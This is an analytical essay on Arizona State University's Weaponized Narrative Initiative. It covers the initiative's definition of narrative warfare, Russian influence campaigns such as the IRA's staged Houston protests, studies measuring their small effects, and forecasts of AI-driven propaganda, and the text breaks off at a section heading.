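# The Weaponized Narrative Initiative of Braden Allenby and Joel Garreau

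## The initiative and its central claim

The Weaponized Narrative Initiative was a project at Arizona State University that Braden Allenby and Joel Garreau launched in early 2017. They used the term "weaponized narrative" for the use of stories, spread mostly through digital media, to turn an opposing society against itself. They wanted to understand how states and armed groups do this and to find ways to respond. In their view, weaponized narrative is a form of conflict in its own right, Russia is currently the best at it, and the United States is badly placed to resist it despite its military strength.

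### Founders, texts and later history

Allenby is a professor of civil and environmental engineering who also teaches engineering ethics, and he had recently written a book on emerging technologies and future conflict. Garreau was a longtime Washington Post reporter before becoming a professor of law, culture and values at ASU's law school. Both came to the subject more from technology and culture than from Russian studies, which helps explain why their argument is so broad.

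In *An ASU group is on the hunt for weapons of mass disinformation* (2018), published by ASU's student newspaper, The State Press, Garreau said that he and some colleagues suspected Russian interference during the 2016 US election campaign but kept quiet for fear that people would "think we're nuts". They started the project after the election, once evidence came out. It was based at the Center on the Future of War, a partnership between ASU and New America, a think tank in Washington. The founding date is unclear. *Narrative, cyberspace and the 21st century art of war* (2017), published by the defense technology outlet C4ISRNET on January 22, already called Allenby and Garreau the initiative's co-directors, but in April ASU News described them as still setting it up.

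The initiative had a research directorate and an operations directorate. Garreau said the first would work out what was going on and the second would do something about it. The initiative invited the public to report suspected attacks and suggest defenses, according to a copy of its home page text on LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organizations. The operations directorate also wanted ideas on how weaponized narrative could be "utilized", so the project was not purely defensive. Cyndi Coon, its producing director, brought in people from creative fields, and the wider team included scholars of strategic communication and veterans of the Marine Corps and Air Force. Garreau also hosted a podcast, according to Chartable.

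Three texts from 2017 have similar titles and are easy to mix up. On January 3 both founders published *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace* in Defense One, a national security news site. ("Battlespace" is a military word for the whole environment in which a conflict is fought; here it takes in a society's media and beliefs.) In March both men edited a report, *Weaponized Narrative: The New Battlespace*. The Center on the Future of War's *Research* page describes this as the initiative's first report and says that the Center distributed it at its Future of War Conference in Washington. Allenby spoke at that year's conference to an audience that included officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and the White House. In June came the *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative* (2017), which Allenby wrote alone. A shorter and somewhat different version followed that summer in the policy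 magazine Issues in Science and Technology, as *The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?*

The original initiative has since wound down, though work on the subject continues at ASU. A later version of the Center's research page lists weaponized narrative among the projects that the Center "has created and managed". In 2023 ASU and New America launched the Future Security Initiative under the Center's co-directors, Peter Bergen and Daniel Rothenberg. The Future Security Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes a current Weaponized Narrative Project that builds on a "prior effort" by Garreau and Allenby, who are now faculty affiliates. The project's director is Ajit Maan, a philosopher and the author of *Narrative Warfare*. Her CV, hosted by ASU, lists membership of the original initiative's "Brain Trust". When C4ISRNET interviewed her and Allenby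 in 2017, Allenby traced the phenomenon to recent advances in science and technology, while Maan stressed that the power of narrative is older than those advances.

Other parts of the university took up related work. ASU's Threatcasting Lab held a workshop on the future of weaponized narrative and published the results as *Information Disorder Machines*, which reuses some of the initiative's wording. In March 2021 the Global Security Initiative, a separate ASU unit, opened a Center on Narrative, Disinformation, and Strategic Influence under Scott Ruston (ASU News, *New ASU center to fight disinformation campaigns that threaten democracy*, 2021). The Future Security Initiative also runs a project on Chinese "cognitive warfare", a later and broader military term for attacks on how people perceive, think and decide.

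### What counts as a weaponized narrative

Allenby uses "narrative" to mean more than a story. In the sense the word took on in the social sciences and humanities from the 1970s, it is the framework through which people make sense of events and know who they are. His simplest example in Issues in Science and Technology is an advertisement that told young Americans they were "in the Pepsi Generation". Pepsi attached its drink to their existing wish for freedom and sold them a picture of themselves. Allenby considers narrative a form of power because it can lead people, without force, to want what the storyteller wants them to want.

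The definition in the June white paper has three working parts:

- **Means:** disinformation (false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose), fake news, social media and other communication technologies, with which the attacker creates stories.
- **Method:** creating or deepening complexity, confusion, and political and social divisions.
- **Aim:** subverting an adversary's institutions, identity, civilization and will.

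The closest reading of this definition is in *Weaponized Narrative*, a master's thesis by Calvin Peterson, a US Air Force major. Peterson (2018) divides Allenby's definition in much the same way, into medium, method and intent, but objects that naming particular media ties it to the technology of 2017 and does not explain why some media are listed and others are not. Peterson also objects that the method appears twice, once as creating stories and again as creating confusion and schisms. Peterson's shorter version is story-based communication that foments political and social schisms to subvert an adversary's institutions, identities or will.

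That is a better definition, mostly because it emphasizes intent. An influence operation, meaning an organized and often covert effort to shape what a population believes or does, may have a limited goal, such as changing a vote or a policy. Peterson points out that most older military terms concern changing someone's behavior or decisions to the user's benefit. Weaponized narrative adds the intent to damage the society itself. The attacker therefore doesn't need a convincing story of their own. Allenby writes in the Issues essay that casting doubt on the stories and institutions a society already has may be enough.

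The drawback is that intent is hard to observe. Peterson concedes this, noting that a foreign campaign may draw on sincere opinions that domestic leaders already hold and promote, and that people who share those opinions have strong reasons not to see an attack. Of two identical posts, one could be ordinary politics and the other part of a weaponized narrative, depending on who wrote them and why.

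The story also doesn't have to be false. The tactics in the white paper include the timed release of stolen internal documents and emails, which can be genuine. Publicity for the initiative tended to obscure this by describing the concept more narrowly than Allenby defined it. ASU News wrote of "distorted information", and The State Press wrote of made-up false information.

The wording of the definition kept changing during 2017. The January article does not specify any means. In the summer essay, Allenby moved disinformation and fake news from the definition to the older practices that weaponized narrative builds on. He also dropped "will" from the aims. He says the definition is deliberately vague because the techniques were changing too fast for a more precise one.

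The Issues essay also added two exclusions. Commercial stories generally do not count, although attackers may borrow techniques from advertisers. Nor do stories that a regime tells its own people to gain or keep power, such as the "Big Lie" of Nazi and Soviet propaganda or the tales of Mother Russia and religious orthodoxy that support Vladimir Putin at home. The same story, or even the same broadcast, can fit the definition for one audience and be excluded for another. For example, Russian media revived the idea of "Novorossiya", which presents parts of Ukraine as historically Russian. It fits the definition when aimed at eastern Ukrainians, because it eased an invasion, but not when aimed at Russians, to whom it advertised their country's return to greatness.

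### Tactical and strategic use

Allenby distinguishes between tactical and strategic uses of weaponized narrative. Tactical use serves a particular conflict, such as the one in Ukraine. Strategic use weakens a powerful rival over years until it can no longer obstruct the attacker. His example is Russia's broad interference in American and European elections, which he interprets as a long effort to divide the West.

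Ukraine is a slightly odd example, since the white paper's tactical goal is to get results without conventional war, and Russia sent troops. Allenby told C4ISRNET that Russia combined the stories with fomented insurgency and the "little green men", soldiers without insignia. This combination avoided a military reply from outside. Allenby said that subverting an opponent this way costs far less than a conventional attack, and that it did not justify a conventional response under the UN Charter. He judged the taking of Crimea effective but would not yet call it a strategic success.

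Weaponized narrative is an asymmetric strategy, one that lets a weaker power avoid a stronger one's advantages and attack where it is exposed. In Allenby's account, Russia and China moved the contest elsewhere because no country could match American conventional forces. Much of it now takes place in the gray zone, meaning hostile action between states that stays below open war. As evidence of intent, he cites General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, who wrote in 2013 that nonmilitary means had in many cases become more effective than weapons. He also cites two Chinese officers, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, who predicted in their 1999 book *Unrestricted Warfare* that the boundary between war and non-war would disappear. Both sources describe how war is changing, but neither is evidence of how well any particular campaign worked.

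Allenby also uses "strategic" in a second sense. Troll farms, leaks and campaigns against reliable news outlets are tools, and he reserves "strategy" for the long plan they serve, such as the gradual subversion of the Baltic states. On this usage, a single fake story is part of a weaponized narrative if there is a plan behind it, but is not one by itself.

### From overload to division

Allenby and Garreau begin their explanation of weaponized narrative with information overload. In the Defense One article, they write that people, institutions and cultures are all, among other things, "information-processing mechanisms", and that the volume and speed of what they must process have exploded. The white paper cites 2014 figures from the marketing writer Susan Gunelius: every minute, Facebook users shared nearly 2.5 million pieces of content, Twitter users posted nearly 300,000 tweets and YouTube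 users uploaded 72 hours of video. Allenby says readers needn't accept the exact numbers. The larger problem is that the figures count what everyone posts, and no individual reads more than a sliver of it, so they show a growing supply of information, which is not quite the same as a growing burden on each person.

In this account, overloaded people retreat into simpler stories. People cannot stand an absence of meaning, and they see heroes and bears even in a random scatter of stars. When the stories they grew up with no longer explain the world, they look for a strong, easy one that restores a sense of identity. According to Allenby, a Bedouin teenager newly arrived in Cairo and an older American without a college education in the rural South are both in this position. People who identify mainly with a state tend to fall back on nationalism and a mythical golden age, while those who identify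 with a faith or culture tend to fall back on fundamentalism.

People form closed communities around such stories and trust only fellow believers. Accepting the story is emotionally satisfying and, in Allenby and Garreau's word, "inoculates" them against awkward facts. Allenby adds that a defensive story like this usually grows stronger when challenged. His example is Russia, where poverty and corruption reinforce the story of national greatness because that story is what people have left. The founders call a culture "post-factual" when its people judge a claim by whether it fits their group's story rather than by the evidence. Allenby's examples are people on the left who reject vaccines and genetically modified crops, and people on the right who reject climate science and evolution.

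Anger and fear come next. A story that defines a group also defines outsiders, who start to look dangerous or morally unfit. Media that depend on strong emotion encourage this, and a skilled attacker can too. The Defense One article rejects the old assumption that truth wins in the end, arguing that people can overwhelm it by constantly repeating a falsehood, particularly if their audience's existing story has prepared it to believe them.

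Institutions then lose authority for two reasons. Believers stop trusting courts, newspapers and agencies outside the group, and the institutions themselves get worse at their jobs because their tasks are becoming more complicated while their staff and the public want simpler answers. Allenby singles out the US military as an institution that values tradition and changes slowly compared with an online campaign.

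By this point an adversary can gain a good deal at little risk. The victim is divided, its leaders struggle to agree on a response, and nothing has happened that would clearly justify using force. Allenby and Garreau describe the process as a self-reinforcing loop, in which each new division gives the adversary more to exploit.

The adversary comes late in this chain. Overload and retreat would continue even if the Russian government did nothing, and Allenby himself says that Russia took advantage of divisions in the United States and Ukraine but did not create them. The initiative is making two claims, one about a weakness in modern societies and one about how much foreign attackers add to it, and either could be true without the other. They are easy to confuse, as an example in the Issues essay shows. In May 2017 a small group of far-right protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, chanted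 "Russia is our friend!", and Allenby takes this as a measure of the success of Russia's courtship of the far right. The chant shows that some sympathy existed, but it is very little evidence of where that sympathy came from.

The white paper also gives little evidence for the psychological steps in its argument. It refers several times to evolutionary psychology, behavioral economics and neuroscience, but none of its seven footnotes cites an experiment in any of these fields. Each step is plausible on its own, but the founders assert, without testing, that information overload in particular drives people into closed groups, rather than, say, economic loss or party politics. Nine years later, Wood (2026) wrote in *Weaponized narratives* that scholars of media and conflict still lacked an integrated psychological account of how such stories gain influence, and proposed a four-stage model to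 supply one.

### Why the United States, and what might follow

Any open society could suffer this way, but Allenby and Garreau think the United States is the most exposed because of the ideas behind its institutions. Allenby calls it the world's leading Enlightenment power, after the eighteenth-century movement that replaced religious and traditional authority with observation and reason. The country's founders drew on Locke, Montesquieu and Voltaire to design a system based on individual rights, a balance of powers and the rule of law. That system needs informed citizens who can weigh evidence and judge for themselves. If information now overwhelms even the cleverest individual, citizens can no longer do this, and power passes to whoever is best at telling stories. The January article calls it a "reasonable hypothesis" that the Enlightenment age of the individual "is clearly ending".

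Allenby thinks the Enlightenment succeeded so well, producing so much technology, growth and complexity, that its tools no longer fit the world it made. He therefore considers an attack on the credibility of reasoned public argument the ultimate asymmetric attack on a country that has little else holding it together. Garreau made the point more concretely in ASU Now's *The dangers of weaponized narratives* (2017), saying that opponents are trying to break up Americans' basic agreement about what it means to be an American.

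There is also a more practical argument, which is probably stronger. American law firmly separates military from civilian authority and government from private business. A campaign that uses stolen personal data, private platforms and fake news sites crosses both boundaries, so no single body is clearly responsible for responding to it. This argument would hold even if the grand claim about the Enlightenment were wrong.

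Allenby and Garreau's own examples weaken the grand claim. They see the same post-factual shift in Poland, Hungary, Turkey, France and the Philippines, and the white paper describes Turkey, Hungary and Poland as already moving toward what Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called "illiberal democracy". If countries with quite different founding ideas have moved further in this direction, it is hard to see a special American weakness. Allenby also grants that American divisions in 2017 may well have been no worse than those before the Civil War or during Vietnam.

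The outcome that most worries Allenby and Garreau is "soft authoritarianism". Nazi and Stalinist dictators needed large security forces, violent repression and total control of information, all of which is expensive. A soft authoritarian manages what the public expects, keeps a shaky but real legitimacy, and lets society split into isolated communities that can be played off against one another. The Defense One article uses Putin's Russia as its model, although Allenby admits in his white paper that the Russian version includes occasional state killings. Allenby and Garreau also draw a parallel with medieval Europe, where they say the Church's picture of a divinely ordered chain of being kept the peace because most people could not imagine rebelling against it. They write that weaponized narrative does not necessarily lead to soft authoritarianism, but makes it more likely if democracies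 fail to understand and engage with weaponized narrative.

This part of the argument fits poorly with the definition Allenby settled on a few months later. Soft authoritarians and medieval bishops tell stories to their own people, and the Issues essay excludes such stories from the definition. A foreign attacker could still help bring such a regime about by dividing a country until someone at home learned to rule its factions. But under that definition, the stories that kept the ruler in power would not be weaponized narratives.

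## Whether it is new, and whether it works

Much of Allenby and Garreau's account could describe propaganda of any period, and in the white paper Allenby himself asks whether weaponized narrative is only "old wine in new bottles". British posters in the First World War accused the "Huns" of bayoneting Belgian babies, and information warfare was an important part of the Cold War. Allenby counts character assassination, fake news outlets and planted stories as traditional tools. His example of a new tool is a wave of automated social media posts that spreads falsehoods faster than the target can answer them.

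Allenby replies that eight long-term trends have now come together. Four are familiar from his account of how societies become vulnerable: fast-changing information technology, the retreat into fundamentalism, the decline of trust in shared facts, and the asymmetric strategies of Russia and China. He adds that manipulators can now learn much more about human weaknesses from behavioral science. Russia, China and some Islamic movements reject the "universal values" that the victors of 1945 wrote into the UN's declaration of human rights. Private armies, multinationals and religious movements increasingly act as powers in their own right. Similar disruption is also occurring in many countries at once, which Allenby takes as a sign that the causes are lasting.

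Most of these trends concern the audience or the world around it, so they would also make older propaganda, such as a poster from 1917, more effective. Allenby therefore has a decent case that conditions have become better for propaganda, but a weaker one that weaponized narrative is new. Military writers have since reached much the same position on cognitive warfare. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) calls it "not new", says new technologies have greatly extended its reach, and notes that it still has no agreed definition.

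### Six differences

In The Strategy Bridge's *Nine Links in the Chain* (2017), Jon Herrmann, a US Air Force intelligence officer, makes the bolder claim that recent weaponized narratives differ from old propaganda as much as a nuclear weapon differs from a conventional bomb. He lists six differences, most of which are matters of degree.

| Difference | Herrmann's claim | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|
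| Vector | Information spreads itself and can reach the whole world | Degree: rumors always spread themselves, and radio crossed borders |
| Vulnerability | A sequence of stories can overcome a mind's resistance | Neither: this was as true of minds in 1917 |
| Virulence | Attackers can tailor stories to known mental biases | Degree: older propagandists did this by instinct |
| Scope | Low cost lets millions of people attack | Closest to kind: reaching a foreign public once took a state or a large organization |
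| Speed | An attacker can plant an idea and reinforce it in minutes | Degree, though a large one |
| Synergy | Each of the others multiplies the rest | Depends on evidence of the combined effect |

Scope is the best candidate for a break with the past, but it does not especially favor hostile states. One of Herrmann's examples is Bellingcat, a group that used crowdsourcing to debunk Russian stories about the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine.

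Synergy matters most to Herrmann's argument. He uses the nuclear comparison to argue that enough differences of degree can add up to a difference of kind. But physicists could measure the yield of a nuclear bomb, while Herrmann cites no research showing that a modern campaign does more damage than an old one, only research showing that mental biases exist.

Peterson, the Air Force major who shortened Allenby's definition, looks for the novelty of weaponized narrative in its purpose. He compared it with ten existing terms, including propaganda, military deception and psychological operations, on seven points such as audience, medium and objective. He concluded that only weaponized narrative works by stirring up divisions and aims to subvert the society itself. That may justify the term, but it doesn't show that the practice is new, and Peterson's own history suggests that it isn't. The Soviets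 spread a story that the CIA had developed HIV to keep down nonwhite people. In 1984 they forged letters from the Ku Klux Klan to scare Africans and Asians away from the Summer Olympics. The KGB tried to recruit Martin Luther King Jr. and, when he refused, tried to undermine him. Peterson describes these as attempts to subvert American democracy by worsening racial tension, which fits his definition almost exactly. The difference now, he says, is that the internet gives such efforts more reach with less human contact.

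Peterson also worries that people overuse the word "weaponized". It began as military jargon in the 1950s and has spread rapidly since 1990, and people now apply it to federal funding and political correctness. He cites the journalist John Herrman, who called it "a shortcut to false equivalence" because people use it both for rhetoric that might incite violence and for criticism of that rhetoric. Peterson would keep the word for serious discussion of weapons and conflict, where weaponized narrative belongs only if it does some damage.

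### Gerasimov's article

Allenby's main evidence that Russia had adopted a new strategy was General Gerasimov's 2013 article on nonmilitary means. Western commentators came to call the ideas in it the "Gerasimov doctrine". Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, coined the label on his blog, according to Riddle's *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*. Allenby doesn't use the label in the white paper, but his footnote cites the blog post that made it famous.

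Galeotti publicly apologized in 2018 for the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine". He wrote of the doctrine that "It doesn't exist", as quoted in Fridman's *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"* (2019). In a journal article also from 2018, quoted in the blog post *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018), he compared the phrase to the title of an airport thriller. He thought it suggested a ruthless state machine with a concrete plan, whereas he saw Russia as "an adhocracy rather than a militocracy", full of feuding individuals and interests.

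According to Fridman, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, General Gerasimov was probably drawing on the work of two other Russian officers to persuade Russia's senior politicians to keep investing in the armed forces. Many of these politicians had come to believe that a state could win conflicts without its army. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, adds that he was describing what he believed the United States had done in Libya and during the Arab Spring.

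The apology came too late for the founders to take it into account, and it doesn't clear Russia. If Fridman is right, Russian leaders did find nonmilitary means attractive, which is roughly what Allenby needs. But the article doesn't set out a master plan, and this is a problem for Allenby because he says that troll posts and leaks become weaponized narrative only when they serve a long-term strategy. An opportunistic government might use the same tools without such a strategy.

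### The Houston protests

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organization in St. Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, ran the best-known Russian campaign. Its staff posed as Americans online. In 2016 alone, they produced more than 57,000 posts on Twitter, 2,400 on Facebook and 2,600 on Instagram, according to figures that Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) cite in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*.

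Peterson describes an operation in which the IRA ran two Facebook pages, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America, each with more than 250,000 followers. It used the first to advertise a protest under the slogan "Stop Islamization of Texas" and the second to advertise a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge". It scheduled both for the same time on May 21, 2016, outside the same Houston mosque. Two groups of Americans turned up and confronted each other angrily, but nobody became violent. The operation cost the organizers less than $200.

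This fits the definition of weaponized narrative very well. The organizers lied about who was calling the protest, but they didn't have to make up an event or persuade anyone of any other false claim, because the participants presumably already held the opinions that led them to take part.

It is harder to say how much the Houston operation achieved. Peterson counts it as a success, but he gives no turnout figures, and the pages' follower counts are a poor substitute. He also doesn't show that anyone left the protest more hostile than they arrived, or that the two camps would not have clashed at some other event. Houston is good evidence that a foreign agency could bring strangers onto an American street for very little money, and at that price even a slight effect might satisfy the attacker. But a nonviolent protest falls far short of the subversion of a society that the founders warn about.

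### What researchers have measured

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) conducted the most thorough study of the 2016 campaign, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the election, and collected the posts that would have appeared in each person's feed. This let them compare changes in a person's views with the number of Russian posts that person could have seen.

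The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one IRA post in their feeds over eight months, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most posts arrived through retweets by ordinary users, which gives some support to Herrmann's point that information now spreads itself.

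Eady and colleagues then looked for changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they placed Trump and Hillary Clinton, and how they voted. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and these outcomes. The average association was about 0.05 standard deviations for political positions and 0.06 for perceived polarization (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2, which excludes large effects but not small ones.

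For the vote itself, their model linked exposure to a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range slightly exceeds Trump's winning margins in Wisconsin (0.77 points) and Michigan (less than that), but it applies only to Twitter users. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the effect across the whole electorate would have been far smaller.

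People were not randomly assigned to see the Russian posts, so the study cannot establish cause. The researchers knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They also looked at only one platform and left out the hacking and leaking of emails, which may have mattered more.

Bail and colleagues reached a similar result with a smaller test. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who often used Twitter, in October 2017 and again in November, and checked whether those who interacted with IRA accounts in between had changed. They measured feelings toward the other party, willingness to mix with its members, ideology, opinions on issues, and two kinds of behavior on Twitter. None of the six shifted significantly. The main comparison included only 44 people who had interacted with the accounts, against 1,106 who hadn't, so it could easily have missed a modest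 effect. Broader analyses with more cases had the same result. The people most likely to interact with the trolls already followed mostly politicians and commentators on their own side.

Not every result is null. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022) describes a working paper that found that the frequency and tone of people's tweets changed after IRA accounts contacted them, though this is presented only as a correlation.

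A newer experiment shows that foreign content can change minds under some conditions. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited over 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos by pro-China influencers, some contained Chinese state media, and some had only nonpolitical videos. The influencers made viewers more favorable toward China, by about 0.1 on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched. State media made viewers less favorable, by about half as much. Neither changed how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Tiananmen crackdown, and the researchers don't know whether the changes lasted.

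This is evidence for foreign influence in general more than for weaponized narrative. The most persuasive videos praised China's modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure, and didn't set Americans against one another. The state media videos that did worst tended to criticize the United States or show off Chinese power. A government's attacks on America may therefore backfire when made under its own name, which helps explain why the IRA pretended to be American. Sustained effort doesn't guarantee results either. Taiwan faces constant pressure from Beijing, but a research center its government set up to counter Chinese narratives concluded that China had not been very effective, according to Small Wars Journal.

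### How a story might persuade

Wood built his model to supply the psychology missing from accounts like the founders', and it is one way to explain these mixed results. He distinguishes four kinds of weaponized narrative, based on identity, threat, morality and conspiracy, and proposes that they work in four stages: the audience becomes immersed in the story, sees its own identity in it, feels the emotions it arouses, and then behaves differently.

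If the stages depend on one another, most IRA posts on Twitter probably failed at the first stage. Eady and colleagues found that in the last month of the 2016 campaign, an average feed carried about four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Few readers are likely to become absorbed in a story that reaches them in so few, scattered posts. The heaviest recipients, strong Republicans, already had the identity and feelings that the posts appealed to, so the posts could change little. By this account, the Houston pages did better, since they gathered people around an identity and then gave them something to do.

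Wood combines established theories of how people respond to stories into a model, and applies it to Russia's 2014 campaign in Crimea. The example shows how the model's stages might fit together, but Crimea is a hard place to test them because Russian soldiers were also there. People may change their behavior in response to soldiers without becoming immersed in a story.

### Slow harm

Defenders of the concept can answer that these studies measure the wrong thing. Peterson writes that a weaponized narrative may not achieve its aim for decades, and a survey covering one month or one election could not detect that. Christopher Bail told PsyPost, for *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, that his team had not examined whether trolls influence public trust or the news cycle. There is also some experimental support for lingering harm. *Responses to digital disinformation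 as part of hybrid threats* (2022), a research review, describes "belief echoes", in which a false claim kept shaping people's attitudes even after they had accepted that it was false.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done the most damage in another way, by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of argument over whether Russia had chosen the president encouraged mistrust of elections, which may have made people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This idea is plausible, but awkward for the founders. If the harm comes from believing that an enemy can manipulate the country at will, people who exaggerate the enemy's power add to that harm, even if they mean well.

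The reply that the harm is slow is reasonable, but it can also protect the theory from any evidence, because defenders can answer each null result by saying that the damage is somewhere else or still to come. To test the theory, researchers could track people's trust in elections, courts and the press over several years, comparing those who had more contact with foreign accounts with similar people who had less. They could also check whether trust recovers after a platform removes a troll network. The idea that alarm does the harm is easier to test. Researchers could show some people reports of successful foreign interference and others accurate reports of how little researchers have found, then ask both groups how much they trust the next election. Defenders would need to say beforehand which results would count against them.

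### Foreign attack or domestic weakness

Even clear evidence that division is growing would not show how much of it came from abroad. Allenby grants that Russia did not create the divisions it exploits, and he writes that great empires generally fall because their own institutions and stories fail first. Judging by the proportions in the Twitter study, Americans also wrote most of the political posts there that might have divided them in 2016.

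In *From Epistemic Erosion to Cognitive Conflict*, Kiely and Naydenova compare several domestic causes of vulnerability to cognitive warfare. They blame market-driven reforms, populist government and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the bodies meant to supervise it, and explicitly reject democratic openness as the cause. This supports Allenby's view that the weakness lies at home but contradicts his explanation that the United States is exposed because of its Enlightenment foundations. If they are right, a country could keep those foundations and become much safer by looking after its media and institutions.

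This also makes the language of war less convincing. Bail and colleagues quote the New York Times calling the Russian campaign "the Pearl Harbor of the social media age", but the damage at Pearl Harbor did not depend on earlier quarrels among Americans. Allenby himself calls it a fallacy to see the conflict as mainly military, since its weapons include WikiLeaks, the Russian broadcaster RT and fake websites. But he still writes of weapons and of a conflict that has already started, and a reader could easily conclude that the main task is to defeat an enemy.

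That language can also harm people whose causes an attacker has borrowed. The IRA ran a Facebook page called Blacktivist, which urged African Americans to fight mass incarceration, a cause many Americans sincerely supported. Peterson cites Cedric Richmond, then chairman of the Congressional Black Caucus, who worried that Russian interference would make people resent young campaigners for equality. The Internet Governance Project similarly complains that the misreading of Gerasimov helped turn American social media as a whole into a security problem.

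Hiring people to impersonate Americans and inflame their quarrels is still a hostile act by the Russian government, even if it achieves little, and the authorities have good reason to expose it. But the language of war fits Ukraine, where Russia sent soldiers as well as stories, much better than the United States, where most of the people telling divisive stories were citizens with a right to tell them.

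## What algorithms and AI add

The Russian campaign of 2016 relied on paid staff who wrote posts for large, loosely defined groups of Americans. Between 2017 and 2021, Allenby, Garreau and the people around them predicted that machines would take over this work and do it better, because a machine could learn about each reader individually. There is now a fair amount of evidence to check these predictions against.

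### The forecasts

In his 2017 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Allenby wrote that big data and social media would soon let someone change a voter's behavior with a story designed for that voter alone. His example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign. He knew that experts disagreed about whether such targeting had decided any vote, but thought this didn't matter: "If it isn't already here, it will be soon."

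Later investigations cast doubt on the firm's abilities. It had used a personality quiz app to obtain data on up to 87 million Facebook users, by Facebook's estimate, most of whom had never agreed to this. But in 2020 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. The regulator thought that the firm's models were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained them, and that its marketing may have exaggerated how much data it held. The firm seriously misused personal data, but its work is poor evidence that anyone could steer voters individually.

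*The MADCOM Future* (Chessen, 2017), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed forecast. "MADCOM" is Chessen's name for machine-driven communications tools that use AI to spread propaganda. He expected chatbots to hold convincing conversations, infer people's personalities from their data, test which messages worked, and make fake videos of politicians. Since an extra bot would cost almost nothing, millions of them would argue with one another and drown out human speech. He wrote that within ten years people would be unable to tell whether they were talking to a human online, and that machines would produce most online speech. He sketched three outcomes: unrestricted information warfare, an arms race between propaganda and detection tools, and governments that tightly control information to gain security.

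Chessen cited the initiative's definition of weaponized narrative. In May 2019 he joined a two-day workshop that the initiative hosted at ASU. About 50 people from universities, companies and the military attended, according to ASU News' *Fighting the threats of the future now*. They used "threatcasting", a method developed by the futurist Brian David Johnson. Experts first describe current trends. Groups of three or four then write a short story about one person facing a threat ten years in the future, and work backward to find warning signs and things people could do now.

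The groups produced 24 stories, which Johnson analyzed in *Information Disorder Machines*. In one, set in San Antonio in November 2028, foreign-backed accounts spread two fake videos. A woman sees one of socialists confiscating guns to rig the election, and a man sees one of right-wing militias beating women who try to vote. They go to the same polling station, and she shoots him. The story closely resembles what the Internet Research Agency did outside the Houston mosque in 2016, but it adds fake video and a rifle.

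An "information disorder machine" is an automated system that targets a whole group or region, then adapts its messages to each person in real time. The participants imagined many users besides hostile states, including corporations, political parties, domestic extremists and companies secretly acting for a foreign government. Several stories had no adversary, and people's own fears and prejudices did the damage. Johnson concluded that technology is a catalyst for existing social conditions. This view is more modest than the term "machine" implies, and it fits the evidence from 2016 fairly well.

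The workshop is weaker as a forecast. Johnson told ASU News, "We don't want to make predictions", but his summary states that adversaries "will" use these machines to incite violence. Every story featured individually targeted messages, which is not surprising, since the organizers had asked participants to imagine how AI might speed up weaponized narrative. The exercise gives no probabilities, and its 24 stories are not independent evidence because they all came from the same workshop.

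### Thinking spread across people and machines

Allenby (2019) moved on from individually designed stories. In *5G, AI, and big data*, he argued that connected devices, networks, data storage, AI programs and the people who use them were becoming a "cognitive infrastructure". He defined cognition by functions such as perception, learning, reasoning, memory and communication, and didn't require a human brain to perform them. Sensors can do some of the perceiving, servers the remembering and AI the reasoning. He cited Russia's 2016 campaign as one activity that relied on this infrastructure.

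By 2021 Allenby was calling it a "cognitive ecosystem". In *World Wide Weird*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he borrows an example from Edwin Hutchins, who watched a crew navigate a naval vessel in the 1980s, before GPS. Sailors, charts and instruments each supplied part of the calculation of the ship's position, and nobody aboard carried out the whole process. Allenby thinks people today are in a similar situation, except that the system is global and much of it learns by itself.

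The 2017 account described attackers telling stories to overloaded people. If machines now do part of people's thinking, an attacker can also influence what those machines collect, rank or repeat, and the victim may never see anything the attacker wrote.

In the later account, Allenby also blames a wider range of actors. He writes that American activists of all kinds now use weaponized narratives on their own supporters, and one of his main examples of the ecosystem's power is China's social credit system, which tracks Chinese citizens' behavior. Neither example fits well with his 2017 definition, which excludes stories for a home audience.

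He also revives "reflexive control," a Soviet theory from the 1970s about feeding people stories so that they freely choose what the storyteller has already chosen for them. Allenby says this was difficult with the technology of the time, but that Russia appears to have managed it with at least some American voters in 2016. The studies of that campaign give this claim little support. It is also hard to check, because people under reflexive control would, by definition, believe they had made up their own minds.

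The cognitive ecosystem is too broad to test as a whole, but researchers can test some of the ways machines might amplify a weaponized narrative. Algorithms can rank what people see, AI models can write and tailor messages, and chatbots can repeat false material that someone has planted.

### Ranking what people see

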